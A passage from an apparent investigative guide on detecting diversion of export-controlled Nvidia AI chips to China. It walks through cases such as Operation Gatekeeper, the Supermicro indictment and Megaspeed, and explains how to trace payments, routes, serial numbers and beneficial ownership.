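2,107 × 10 kW ≈ 21 MW,

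before cooling. That is twice the 10 megawatts at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommends additional scrutiny. Forging a lease is fairly easy, but a forger can't give a building a 21-megawatt connection.

Company-1 said it was storing the servers in a rented warehouse, which should have raised questions. In the Earthmade case, a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips came to about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, the 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million. A buyer may have a good reason to leave so much equipment boxed up while it loses value, such as a delay in building a data centre, which the builder and the local planning office could confirm.

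### Who pays?

Prosecutors built much of their case against ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, on bank records. The company's stated customers abroad had never paid it, according to a complaint quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The money came instead from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 with exporting chips through the company, and neither entered a plea at the first hearing.

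Prosecutors allege that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. A freight forwarder normally charges for moving goods and doesn't pay for the goods. One that does may be paying on a customer's behalf, but then it should be able to name the customer and produce a record of the customer's matching payment.

The bank that pays for a chip order may not be in the country where the money originated. Hsu received money from Chinese sources through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop. A seller who saw only the last transfer would have seen a payment from a country to which exports needed no licence. An investigator with a court order can ask each bank where it received the money from and compare the dates of the transfers.

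### Does the route make sense?

The 27 Earthmade servers travelled from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to a packing list cited in the indictment. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator of Lui's allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. The American paperwork for the first leg could look in order because exports of such servers to Malaysia did not need a licence at the time. The Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* adds that Lui and others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents about the final destination.

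US export filings track a shipment only to its declared destination. To trace the next leg, an investigator needs Malaysian customs to provide the import entry and any later export entry. If the chips never left Malaysia, someone there should be able to show them.

Some routes look suspicious from the first export filing. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company declared exports of "adapter groups" and "adapter modules" with an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport as the ultimate destination. It stated that no licence was needed and left the field for the control-list number blank. Under BIS's definitions, a forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee, and an air-freight facility has no obvious use for three pallets of adapters. After a warehouse led agents to the company, they searched the export database for its name in May and found that these filings went back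 two months. A routine search for filings with a blank control-list number and a freight facility as the final address might have found them sooner, although it would probably also return many filings from careless but honest exporters.

In June 2025, agents at a New Jersey warehouse found a pallet with a packing slip for export to Germany, although the staff said they handled only imports. An employee of a Shenzhen technology company had registered the German company at a German consulate in China, using his Chinese passport. After the agents' visit, the destination on the papers changed to a company in Taipei. Changing the recipient while the goods are still in the warehouse isn't illegal in itself, but the investigator should keep a copy of both versions and ask the forwarder who ordered the change.

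### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, prosecutors made public Operation Gatekeeper, a joint investigation by BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. It links Hsu's purchases in Texas to warehouses in New York and New Jersey and to buyers in China.

Hsu bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He acknowledged in writing that controlled goods had to stay in the United States without a licence, and he produced false end-user certificates stating that they would, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect a consignment himself. It left for Singapore on 25 November with papers describing it as "Computer Servers" and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. Less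 than three weeks later, on 14 March, Hsu's company arranged to collect more chips from the supplier's distribution centre. (Fox calls it only "Houston Company-1", but the dates and details match Hao Global.)

Roughly two thirds of the $160 million most often cited for the case is the value of chips that never reached China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the chips that Hsu and others exported or attempted to export at $160 million or more. Hao Global had paid about $53 million, and prosecutors estimated that chips worth about $50 million reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to US attorney Nicholas Ganjei, agents prevented about $100 million more from leaving.

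Ganjei called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China funded the purchases. At least $1.5 million came directly from a Hong Kong logistics company that was also the customer for goods in the warehouses. That payment is the clearest documented link between the buyer in Texas and the people handling the chips near New York.

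The Hong Kong company and its associates allegedly told sellers that the goods were for customers in the United States, or in places that needed no licence, such as Taiwan and Thailand. Fox names no Thai customer, so this allegation is less specific than the evidence about Hao Global's certificates.

On 10 May 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told agents that a Chinese client's orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of pallets but left out the contents, which such paperwork normally includes. So-called engineers came to "test and inspect" each delivery, and he had photographed them working on Nvidia boards. Fox doesn't explain what led the agents to him, though shipping records show one of Hao Global's consignments at his company's New York warehouse in March.

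Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the company's New Jersey warehouse. He watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that appears not to exist. One of the men told him the relabeling was for "export purposes". When agents returned the next day, the boxes had new serial numbers and were labeled as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. The agents removed goods worth about $30 million, including 91 boards with eight H200 chips each. Those 728 chips count as 728 H100-equivalents by TPP.

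In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), Christopher O'Neill, another Commerce Department agent, describes how the relabelling led investigators to Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn. One of the workers said that Gong had hired him, paid him in cash or by cheque, and added him to a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". A photograph in the chat showed a list of consignments, identified by shipping marks that began with SD. The warehouse's delivery orders used marks in the same format, which tied the messages to the pallets. After the goods disappeared, someone added the worker to another chat, named after the Hong Kong company and its "label changing service".

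The owners of the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return and said an American company would pay if the agent wrote a fictitious invoice. But the owner first wanted people he trusted to inspect the chips, and he sent the agent six names. At least four belonged to employees of an IT company in Virginia, a subsidiary of a Beijing firm. The Virginia company's president, Benlin Yuan, allegedly organised the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention where the chips were going. The shipping papers named none of these people. Investigators learned of them through the request for an inspection.

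BIS sent the owners' lawyer a formal notice on 3 June. In the following days, people at the Beijing and Virginia companies allegedly worked out a history in which a Singapore company bought the goods and sold them to a Colorado company, which leased them to the Virginia firm. They listed the contracts and invoices that would have to be filled in. Yuan reportedly objected that the dates would not fit and that the authorities would have doubts. An investigator who receives papers like these can ask the original supplier for its copies and compare the files' creation dates with the dates printed on the contracts.

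By then, an employee of the Virginia company was cooperating with the agents. He sent them photographs of another 85 chips in its office, older A100s worth about $663,000, and then the bill of lading when a truck took them away. These chips were on the pallet that agents found in the import-only warehouse.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, according to The Wire China.

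People did more than documents to expose the part of the network near New York. The warehouse representative, the undercover agent and the cooperating employee each showed investigators something that the filings concealed. Investigators then used records to connect those findings to companies and payments. British and American agencies found Khan's network in much the same way, although the investigators in the New York case made those connections within weeks.

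### Do the serial numbers turn up where declared?

In principle, an inspector who has the manufacturer's list of serial numbers can check whether the buyer has the chips just by visiting. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly defeated this check more than once.

The indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at Company-1 to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

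Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They give no total for the rest of the period, although press summaries sometimes present the $510 million as the total that reached China.

Supermicro's own auditors came in August 2025. The person responsible for the audit was allegedly away from the site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent him photographs and videos of dummy servers with false labels, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China chip war*. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China. BIS later told Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting its orders. Dummies were also used in a second audit, and BIS put a hold on Company-1's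 shipments.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. On 18 December, surveillance cameras in the rented warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and answered questions. The recordings are the strongest public evidence of the staging, but BIS had suspected diversion for some time before they were made, and the public accounts do not explain what led it to.

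The auditors in August compared stickers with a list, but stickers can be moved. They would have done better to have machines switched on and read the serial numbers from the running systems, which a replica cannot supply. The inspector must be the one to choose the machines, and must do so at random.

A small sample goes a long way when many machines are missing. An indictment in Keelung, Taiwan, alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Suppose that a buyer in this position had replaced all 74 with dummies and kept the other 56. The chance that five randomly chosen machines would all be genuine is

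(56/130) × (55/129) × (54/128) × (53/127) × (52/126) ≈ 0.013,

or about one in 75. If only a handful of the 130 were missing, five would usually not be enough and the inspector would have to test far more.

Checking repair records is cheaper. An Nvidia spokesman told Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Whoever holds a diverted machine therefore has a reason not to contact the manufacturer. If a customer buys 2,000 servers and never reports a fault, the manufacturer might ask whether they are running.

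Supermicro's controls led to holds involving Company-1, but the case shows how insiders could weaken those controls. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly managed access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. A sales executive with an interest in the deal should have no say in who audits the customer or when a hold ends.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but he may have entered the plea in October, since Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported it while Liaw's trial was still due to begin on 2 November. The agreement requires Sun to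 provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's guilty plea settles only his own guilt, but it makes the basic account of the diversion much harder to dismiss. A jury may still want to know what he hopes to gain by testifying.

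Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. In August, the company said an independent review had found that its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to a company in Thailand and then to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

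### Three further cases and a disputed trial

| | Janford Realtor | Earthmade Computer | Keelung indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 400 A100 chips, 50 H200 chips, ten HP supercomputers | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China |
| Value | $3.89 million in payments from China | More than $300 million in hardware | Not given |
| Stated buyer | Janford itself, a supposed realty firm in Tampa | Customers in Malaysia and Singapore | Not given |
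| Route | Through Malaysia and Thailand to China | Through Malaysia and Singapore to China | To China; stops on the way not given |
| What exposed it | Prosecutors cite payments from China and falsified contracts | Prosecutors cite bank records, a packing list and emails | Not given; searches of six homes preceded the charges |
| Legal status | Four people charged in November 2025 | Lui arrested on 1 October 2026; no plea reported | Nine people indicted on 24 August 2026 |

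The Janford figures are the least certain. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, gives the number of A100 chips, the route and the payments, and writes that agents stopped the 50 H200 chips. But Maruccia counts at least 50 H200 chips among those that reached China. The table also can't show how much larger one scheme was than the other, because Janford's value is the money that arrived from China and Earthmade's is the worth of the hardware.

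A prosecution can also be delayed or put at risk of dismissal before trial. In June 2026 a federal judge in Houston, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors in a chip-smuggling case to give the defence unpublished White House papers about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell some chips to approved customers in China. The judge had indicated that he might dismiss the case if the government refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the order on 15 June and delayed the trial. This is apparently the case against Gong and Yuan, who await trial in Houston.

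That dispute was about what prosecutors had to disclose. EconoTimes separately counts "one decision excluding key evidence" among the records of five US prosecutions, but it doesn't identify the case or the evidence. Investigators should therefore keep more than one line of proof. If a court threw out the group chats in a case like Gatekeeper, the payments and bills of lading would still connect the Hong Kong company to the chips, but they would show much less about who knew what.

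### Searching tenders and trade records for chips

Most of the evidence in these prosecutions came from subpoenas, searches and agents on site. A researcher without these powers can still search public procurement records and commercial trade data for the names of restricted chips, as C4ADS did in its September 2026 analysis.

The 56 restricted chips found in six months of Chinese government records were worth $1.7 million. Companies without credentials supplied them under contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the universities and research institutions that bought them had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. This search starts at the buyer's end of the chain, so the investigator first learns who bought the chips and who made the last sale, and can then ask where the supplier got them.

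Trade data can show part of the route between the seller and the place where the chips run. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia averaged about $268,000, close to the price of one of Earthmade's servers, so they were mostly small. Their total of $13.4 million is less than 3 per cent of the value of what prosecutors say went from Company-1 to China in three weeks of 2025.

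C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The chips in Operation Gatekeeper, for example, left the United States described as "adapters", so a search for Nvidia products in export data would have missed them all. An analyst could search for the false descriptions instead, but only after someone has opened a box and found that its contents don't match the description.

These records also can't establish that a sale was illegal. A tender may show an H200 at a Chinese university without showing when it left the United States or whether anyone had a licence. The date matters more now because the United States has allowed some H200 sales to China since January 2026, under conditions TechRadar describes. The more powerful B200 remains restricted. Customs data rarely include serial numbers, so an analyst can seldom prove that a chip in a tender is the one that passed through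 Malaysia.

A company's absence from such records means very little. Universities appear in them because they have to document what they buy with public money. A private company that buys servers for its own data centre need not publish a tender, and if its supplier also describes the goods falsely, neither search will find the purchase. An investigator would then have to start from the building and its power supply, or from someone who had worked there.

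## Establish who owns and controls the buyer

An investigator can usually identify a company's registered shareholders within a day. Learning who profits from the shares and who directs the staff takes much longer, and in a covert purchase all three may be different people. The most detailed public example in the AI trade is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. No court has found that it broke any law, and it denies wrongdoing.

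### Registered owners, beneficial owners and controllers

The registered owner holds legal title to the shares, and the share register is good evidence of that title. But a registered owner may hold shares for somebody else under a private agreement that the register need not mention. To find the beneficial owner, an investigator traces ownership through each corporate shareholder to a person, then checks whether that person paid for the shares and receives the profits. The most useful records are the purchase contract, the bank transfer behind it and any dividend payments.

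Practical control is the power to decide what a company does, and a person can have it without owning any shares. Directors have this power in law, but a director who only lends their name may sign whatever they are sent. Lenders can have some control too, because loan agreements often forbid the borrower to sell equipment without permission. The best evidence tends to be in office papers that show who can release money from the bank account, who approves large orders, and whose instructions the staff follow. Outsiders rarely see these papers, so most public arguments about control rely on weaker evidence, such as shared addresses, shared officers and resignation dates.

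### Megaspeed's three owners in 2023

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer. In March 2023 all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, according to the Los Angeles Times. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who joined the board on 6 March. 7Road International became Megaspeed the next day. Huang already knew the sellers. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang’s other business* (2026) found that the 7Road group had agreed in 2019 to pay one billion yuan for a gaming business owned by her and her company Maple Vale.

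Eight months later the shares moved again, to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company wholly owned by the businessman Tan Yong Pong. Tan became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Huang left Megaspeed's board that November. The Thai newspaper Thairath, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner four days after the change of ownership.

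*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published by The New York Times in October 2025, reported that Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's owners and found no shareholders in China. This was correct according to the register, since Tan is Singaporean. But an extract that lists only the current shareholder omits that a Chinese group had owned the company until March and Huang until November. A seller can order the full shareholder history just as easily. The company had three owners in one year and entered a partnership with Nvidia within days of the last change, which should have prompted somebody to ask what Tan paid for the shares and where he got the money. Aaron Bartnick, a technology-security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed's claims about its ownership were among "many red flags".

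### Who ran Megaspeed after the last transfer

Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025, so by the company's own account she kept some role for 21 months after her name disappeared from the list of directors. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says she remained chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers. The ministry's account is the strongest public evidence of her role, because the police could question her and Megaspeed's staff.

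The non-profit C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's corporate records and concluded that Huang had become the controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026). Capital FM's *Suspected China spy linked to Nvidia’s ex-boss left in 2025, Megaspeed says* (2026) reported that C4ADS also said she was "practically in control" after handing the company over. The transfer to Huang Le Ltd. directly supports the first conclusion. Share records can't establish her later control, because the next transfer, in November, took the shares out of her name.

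Eyewitness accounts support the claim that she later controlled Megaspeed. She was present when BIS officers came to inspect the company on 24 June 2025. The employee who called her the boss, cited by the short seller Culper Research in May 2026, also said that she took part in daily operations. Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price and did not name the employee, so that account would be weak evidence without the ministry's.

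None of this shows that Huang still owned Megaspeed, because a hired chief executive would also give orders. To show that Tan held the shares for her, an investigator would need something like a nominee agreement, or proof that she financed his purchase or received the profits. Tan has been hard to reach. A letter from Senator Cotton's office places him in Shanghai. When reporters visited his registered home in Singapore in October 2025, a relative said he no longer lived there and was believed to be in China.

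Huang also appears on the other side of Megaspeed's trade through her Hong Kong company, VFO, which began in 2018 as a health and beauty business and later supplied Nvidia-branded networking equipment. The Straits Times found 105 trade entries for VFO, of which 90 named Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as the buyer and ten named its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. In another 13 entries, the Indonesian subsidiary was the seller and VFO was the buyer. One consignment can produce several entries, so the entries are not a count of shipments.

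Dealings between companies with a common manager are legal and often routine. Themin Suwardy, an accounting professor, told the newspaper that such deals should be disclosed and made at market prices when the companies have different shareholders. Private companies seldom publish enough to check either. For tracing chips, it matters more that goods moved in both directions, because an investigator who counts only deliveries to a subsidiary will overstate what it holds.

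In April 2025 Huang transferred her VFO shares to Linden Vale, another company in the British Virgin Islands, and on 23 June, the day before BIS's inspection, she resigned as a director. VFO became Pine Vale in August. Nobody has publicly established who owns Linden Vale. It has the same address as Huang Le Ltd., but a registered agent uses that address for many unrelated companies, so the match means little. The shared word "Vale" is a slightly better lead, because Huang had owned Maple Vale before Linden Vale took over VFO. An investigator could ask the agent for the name of whoever instructed it to form Linden Vale, but getting an answer normally takes a court order or a police request.

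### The money behind the purchases

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath's summary. A year later, its total assets had risen from about $33 million to almost $3 billion. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* reports from the company's filings that its liabilities had also reached almost $3 billion. Megaspeed therefore owed nearly as much as its assets were worth, which makes its creditors at least as interesting as its shareholder.

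Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security, and the pledge was still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). An unnamed person told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The person also said such prepayments are common between data-centre firms and their customers.

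That explanation is plausible, because a customer who pays billions before the machines exist will want a claim on them in case the supplier fails, and the pledge gave Apex one. Culper Research instead alleges that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The two explanations overlap, because a large enough prepayment does finance the purchase. Apex would be a hidden buyer, rather than just an important customer, if it could decide what Megaspeed bought and where Megaspeed put the machines. Their contract should show whether it could, but neither company has published it. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

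A lender's records can be more informative than a company register, because a lender who may have to seize the collateral wants an exact description of it. Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?* reports that Reuters searched a credit registry run by China's central bank and found up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, worth about $270 million, that companies connected to Huang's family and associates had used to obtain finance. Much of the equipment was listed at one data centre in Shanghai. Such an entry would help an inspector because it records a quantity of hardware at a place on a date, but it does not show how the servers got to China or that Megaspeed ever had them.

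A reader who looks only at the totals can misread a company's accounts. Megaspeed's 2024 cash-flow statement showed just $844,555 spent on investments, which seems far too little for a company with $3 billion in assets. But that line would not include equipment that Megaspeed bought on credit or meant to resell, or a subsidiary's purchases if the statement covered only the parent. The investigator therefore needs the notes to the accounts and the subsidiaries' own filings. Megaspeed's auditors gave it clean opinions in recent years, which is some evidence that the assets were real at the end of 2024, but auditors do not certify where the machines went afterwards or who uses them.

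### An address that belonged to somebody else

Swiftdata's registered address is a unit in a Singapore business complex. When Straits Times reporters went there in November 2026, an interior design firm said it had been the only occupant for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Its co-founder thought somebody had used the address without asking.

The filings suggest how this may have happened. Swiftdata, Megaspeed and the design firm all have the same company secretary, Khloe Ng Wei Shi. A Singapore company must appoint a secretary, and many hire one from a firm that serves dozens of clients. She or her office may have registered one client at another's address. That would be careless and perhaps improper, but it would not be evidence that the design firm had anything to do with chips. An investigator who links companies by shared addresses and secretaries will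 pick up many innocent firms like this one, and should look for a second, independent link before drawing conclusions about any of them.

The same filings reveal more about Swiftdata, whose only director, Tan, was also Megaspeed's only director. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reports that when reporters tried the address of another of Tan's companies, a co-working space had no record of it. An empty address does not make Swiftdata a front, since a holding company needs no office. But outsiders could therefore find nobody able to say who made decisions for the owner of a $3 billion company. A bank or a chip seller could have insisted on meeting whoever made those decisions before going ahead.

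### 136,000 chips imported and 86,000 counted

Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to count Megaspeed's imports up to November 2025. It arrived at hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors (GPUs). Nvidia had meanwhile catalogued Megaspeed-owned machines equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across the company's sites, according to a passage that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes. The difference is

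136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000,

or 37 per cent of the imports. At the average import price of about $34,000 per GPU, those chips would be worth $1.7 billion. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes that most were of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Customs data record what crossed a border over several years, while Nvidia's catalogue covers what the company saw at particular places on particular days. Several ordinary causes, alone or together, could produce a gap between the two counts.

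| Possible explanation | Innocent or guilty | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrived after Nvidia's count | Innocent | Import dates compared with the dates of the visits |
| Chips were still in boxes that Nvidia did not open | Innocent, if they are still there | Opening the boxes: 50,000 chips would fill about 6,250 eight-chip servers |
| Machines were at a site that Nvidia did not visit | Innocent, if Megaspeed had declared the site | A lease and a power connection of about 60 megawatts |
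| Megaspeed had lawfully sold machines, so they were no longer "Megaspeed-owned" | Innocent | Sale contracts, and serial numbers at the new owner's site |
| The same chips crossed a border twice and entered the data twice | Innocent | Export entries matched with the second import |
| The two counts converted servers and racks into GPUs differently | Innocent | Packing lists with model numbers |
| Somebody sent the chips on to China | Guilty | Onward shipping papers, or serial numbers found in China |
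| Somebody passed them to another barred user outside China | Guilty | Payments, and serial numbers at that user's site |

The power figure uses the same rule of thumb as the Supermicro warehouse estimate, about 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, and Blackwell machines need more. A site that size would be hard to overlook, so if Megaspeed had one, the company could explain most of the gap by inviting an inspector. Double counting is harder to rule out because equipment is known to have moved back and forth between Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and VFO. But it would explain the whole gap only if 50,000 chips had been imported a second time.

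Late arrivals probably explain less. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed had stopped buying Nvidia hardware by mid-2025, so late arrivals matter only if Nvidia did most of its counting before then. The boxed chips are the most ambiguous item. Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still packed. Those chips had not left for China, but a buyer who planned to send them there would also have kept them packed.

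Epoch AI sensibly includes the 50,000 chips in its list of allegedly diverted or missing hardware, while its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them. The gap is a good reason for an inspection, but customs data alone cannot show whether the chips were diverted.

### What Nvidia and the authorities found

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed had blocked some of these efforts. He said the chips often stayed boxed for weeks or months before installation, and Nvidia's people "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating,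 according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

His account left out the government's request for records. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped sales the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The blocked inspections may well have been the reason, but by then Nvidia also knew that the government was interested. On 29 October 2026, 16 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Huang still described its dealings with the company as "normal and not unusual" in an interview. A customer's refusal to let a supplier open the boxes is a red flag, and the supplier should record it the same day, with the name of whoever refused.

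Compliance staff can't allow for a conflict of interest that nobody has told them about. A seller should require everyone, including its chief executive, to disclose personal ties to a customer, and should keep anyone who has them out of decisions about that customer. It should also make one person responsible for export compliance.

Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025 into companies that had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than declared. A year later, they found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence connected with the declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February 2026, and she left the same day. But they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because they assessed that she had given inaccurate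 information to play down her role in Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

People on both sides of the argument can cite that outcome, but its scope is limited. The police did not find that the chips had stayed in Malaysia or decide whether anyone had broken American law, which Singapore does not enforce. Their assessment of who controlled the company counts against Huang. They also lacked evidence from abroad. The ministry says that Supermicro gave only "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

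The American investigation, which began in 2024, is also open. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas but does not regard it as a target, according to an unnamed source cited by KIOS. US officials suspect Alice Huang of being a Chinese spy. China rejects the accusation and the Justice Department has not reached a conclusion, but an investigator can work out who ran Megaspeed without settling that question.

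On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies on the Entity List, citing a risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, thinks this will have little effect because the department left out a provision extending the restriction to chips made outside the United States. Nearly all of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but other US rules on advanced chips may still block some sales to the listed companies.

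### Where registers and ownership rules stop

Much of what is publicly known about Megaspeed comes from Singapore's company register, which anyone can search for a small fee. Reporters used it to find Tan, who may or may not be the true owner. Singapore companies must also record who controls them, but only the authorities can see that record. Unlike Singapore, the British Virgin Islands does not publish companies' shareholders, which is why the trail from VFO ends at Linden Vale.

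A company formed in the United States can be harder to trace than one in Singapore, because state registers mostly omit shareholders. A federal law was meant to fill this gap by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, for a database closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners. The Texas and Colorado companies in the Gatekeeper investigation would therefore have had nothing to file. The Treasury made the change by an interim rule, so an investigator should check whether it has issued a new version.

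BIS's Affiliates Rule takes another approach and makes the seller find out who owns the buyer. As the first section mentioned, it would extend Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) sets out how the counting works. Stakes add up, so two listed companies with 30 and 20 per cent of a buyer reach the threshold together. The rule also works down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer, even though the listed company's economic share is only

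0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

But the test is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that holds 49 per cent of the shares and appoints every director is still below the threshold, although a careful seller would want an explanation. A creditor like Apex, which has a pledge over the equipment but no shares, isn't counted. The rule also doesn't cover companies formed in the United States.

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth mineral exports. When the two governments extended the truce, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. If it takes no further action, the requirements will return unchanged after that date, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

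Lawyers seem to disagree about what a seller must do while the rule is suspended. The rule added red flag 29, which applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much. The exporter must then find out or apply for a licence, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says this duty applies despite the suspension. That is open to doubt, because the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers the rule's amendments to part 732 of the export regulations, where BIS keeps its list of red flags. Asking anyway does a seller little harm, since part-ownership by a listed party would be a warning sign under the older guidance too.

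The rule would not have stopped Megaspeed's purchases even if it had been in force, because it depends on a listed owner and Swiftdata was not on the Entity List until November 2026. It could matter now, because the November listings cover companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand but not Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, the buyer in most of VFO's recorded deals. If Megaspeed owns at least half of the subsidiary, as it presumably does, the restrictions will apply to it automatically once the suspension ends. Until then, a seller who searches the list for the subsidiary's full name will find no exact match.

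### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

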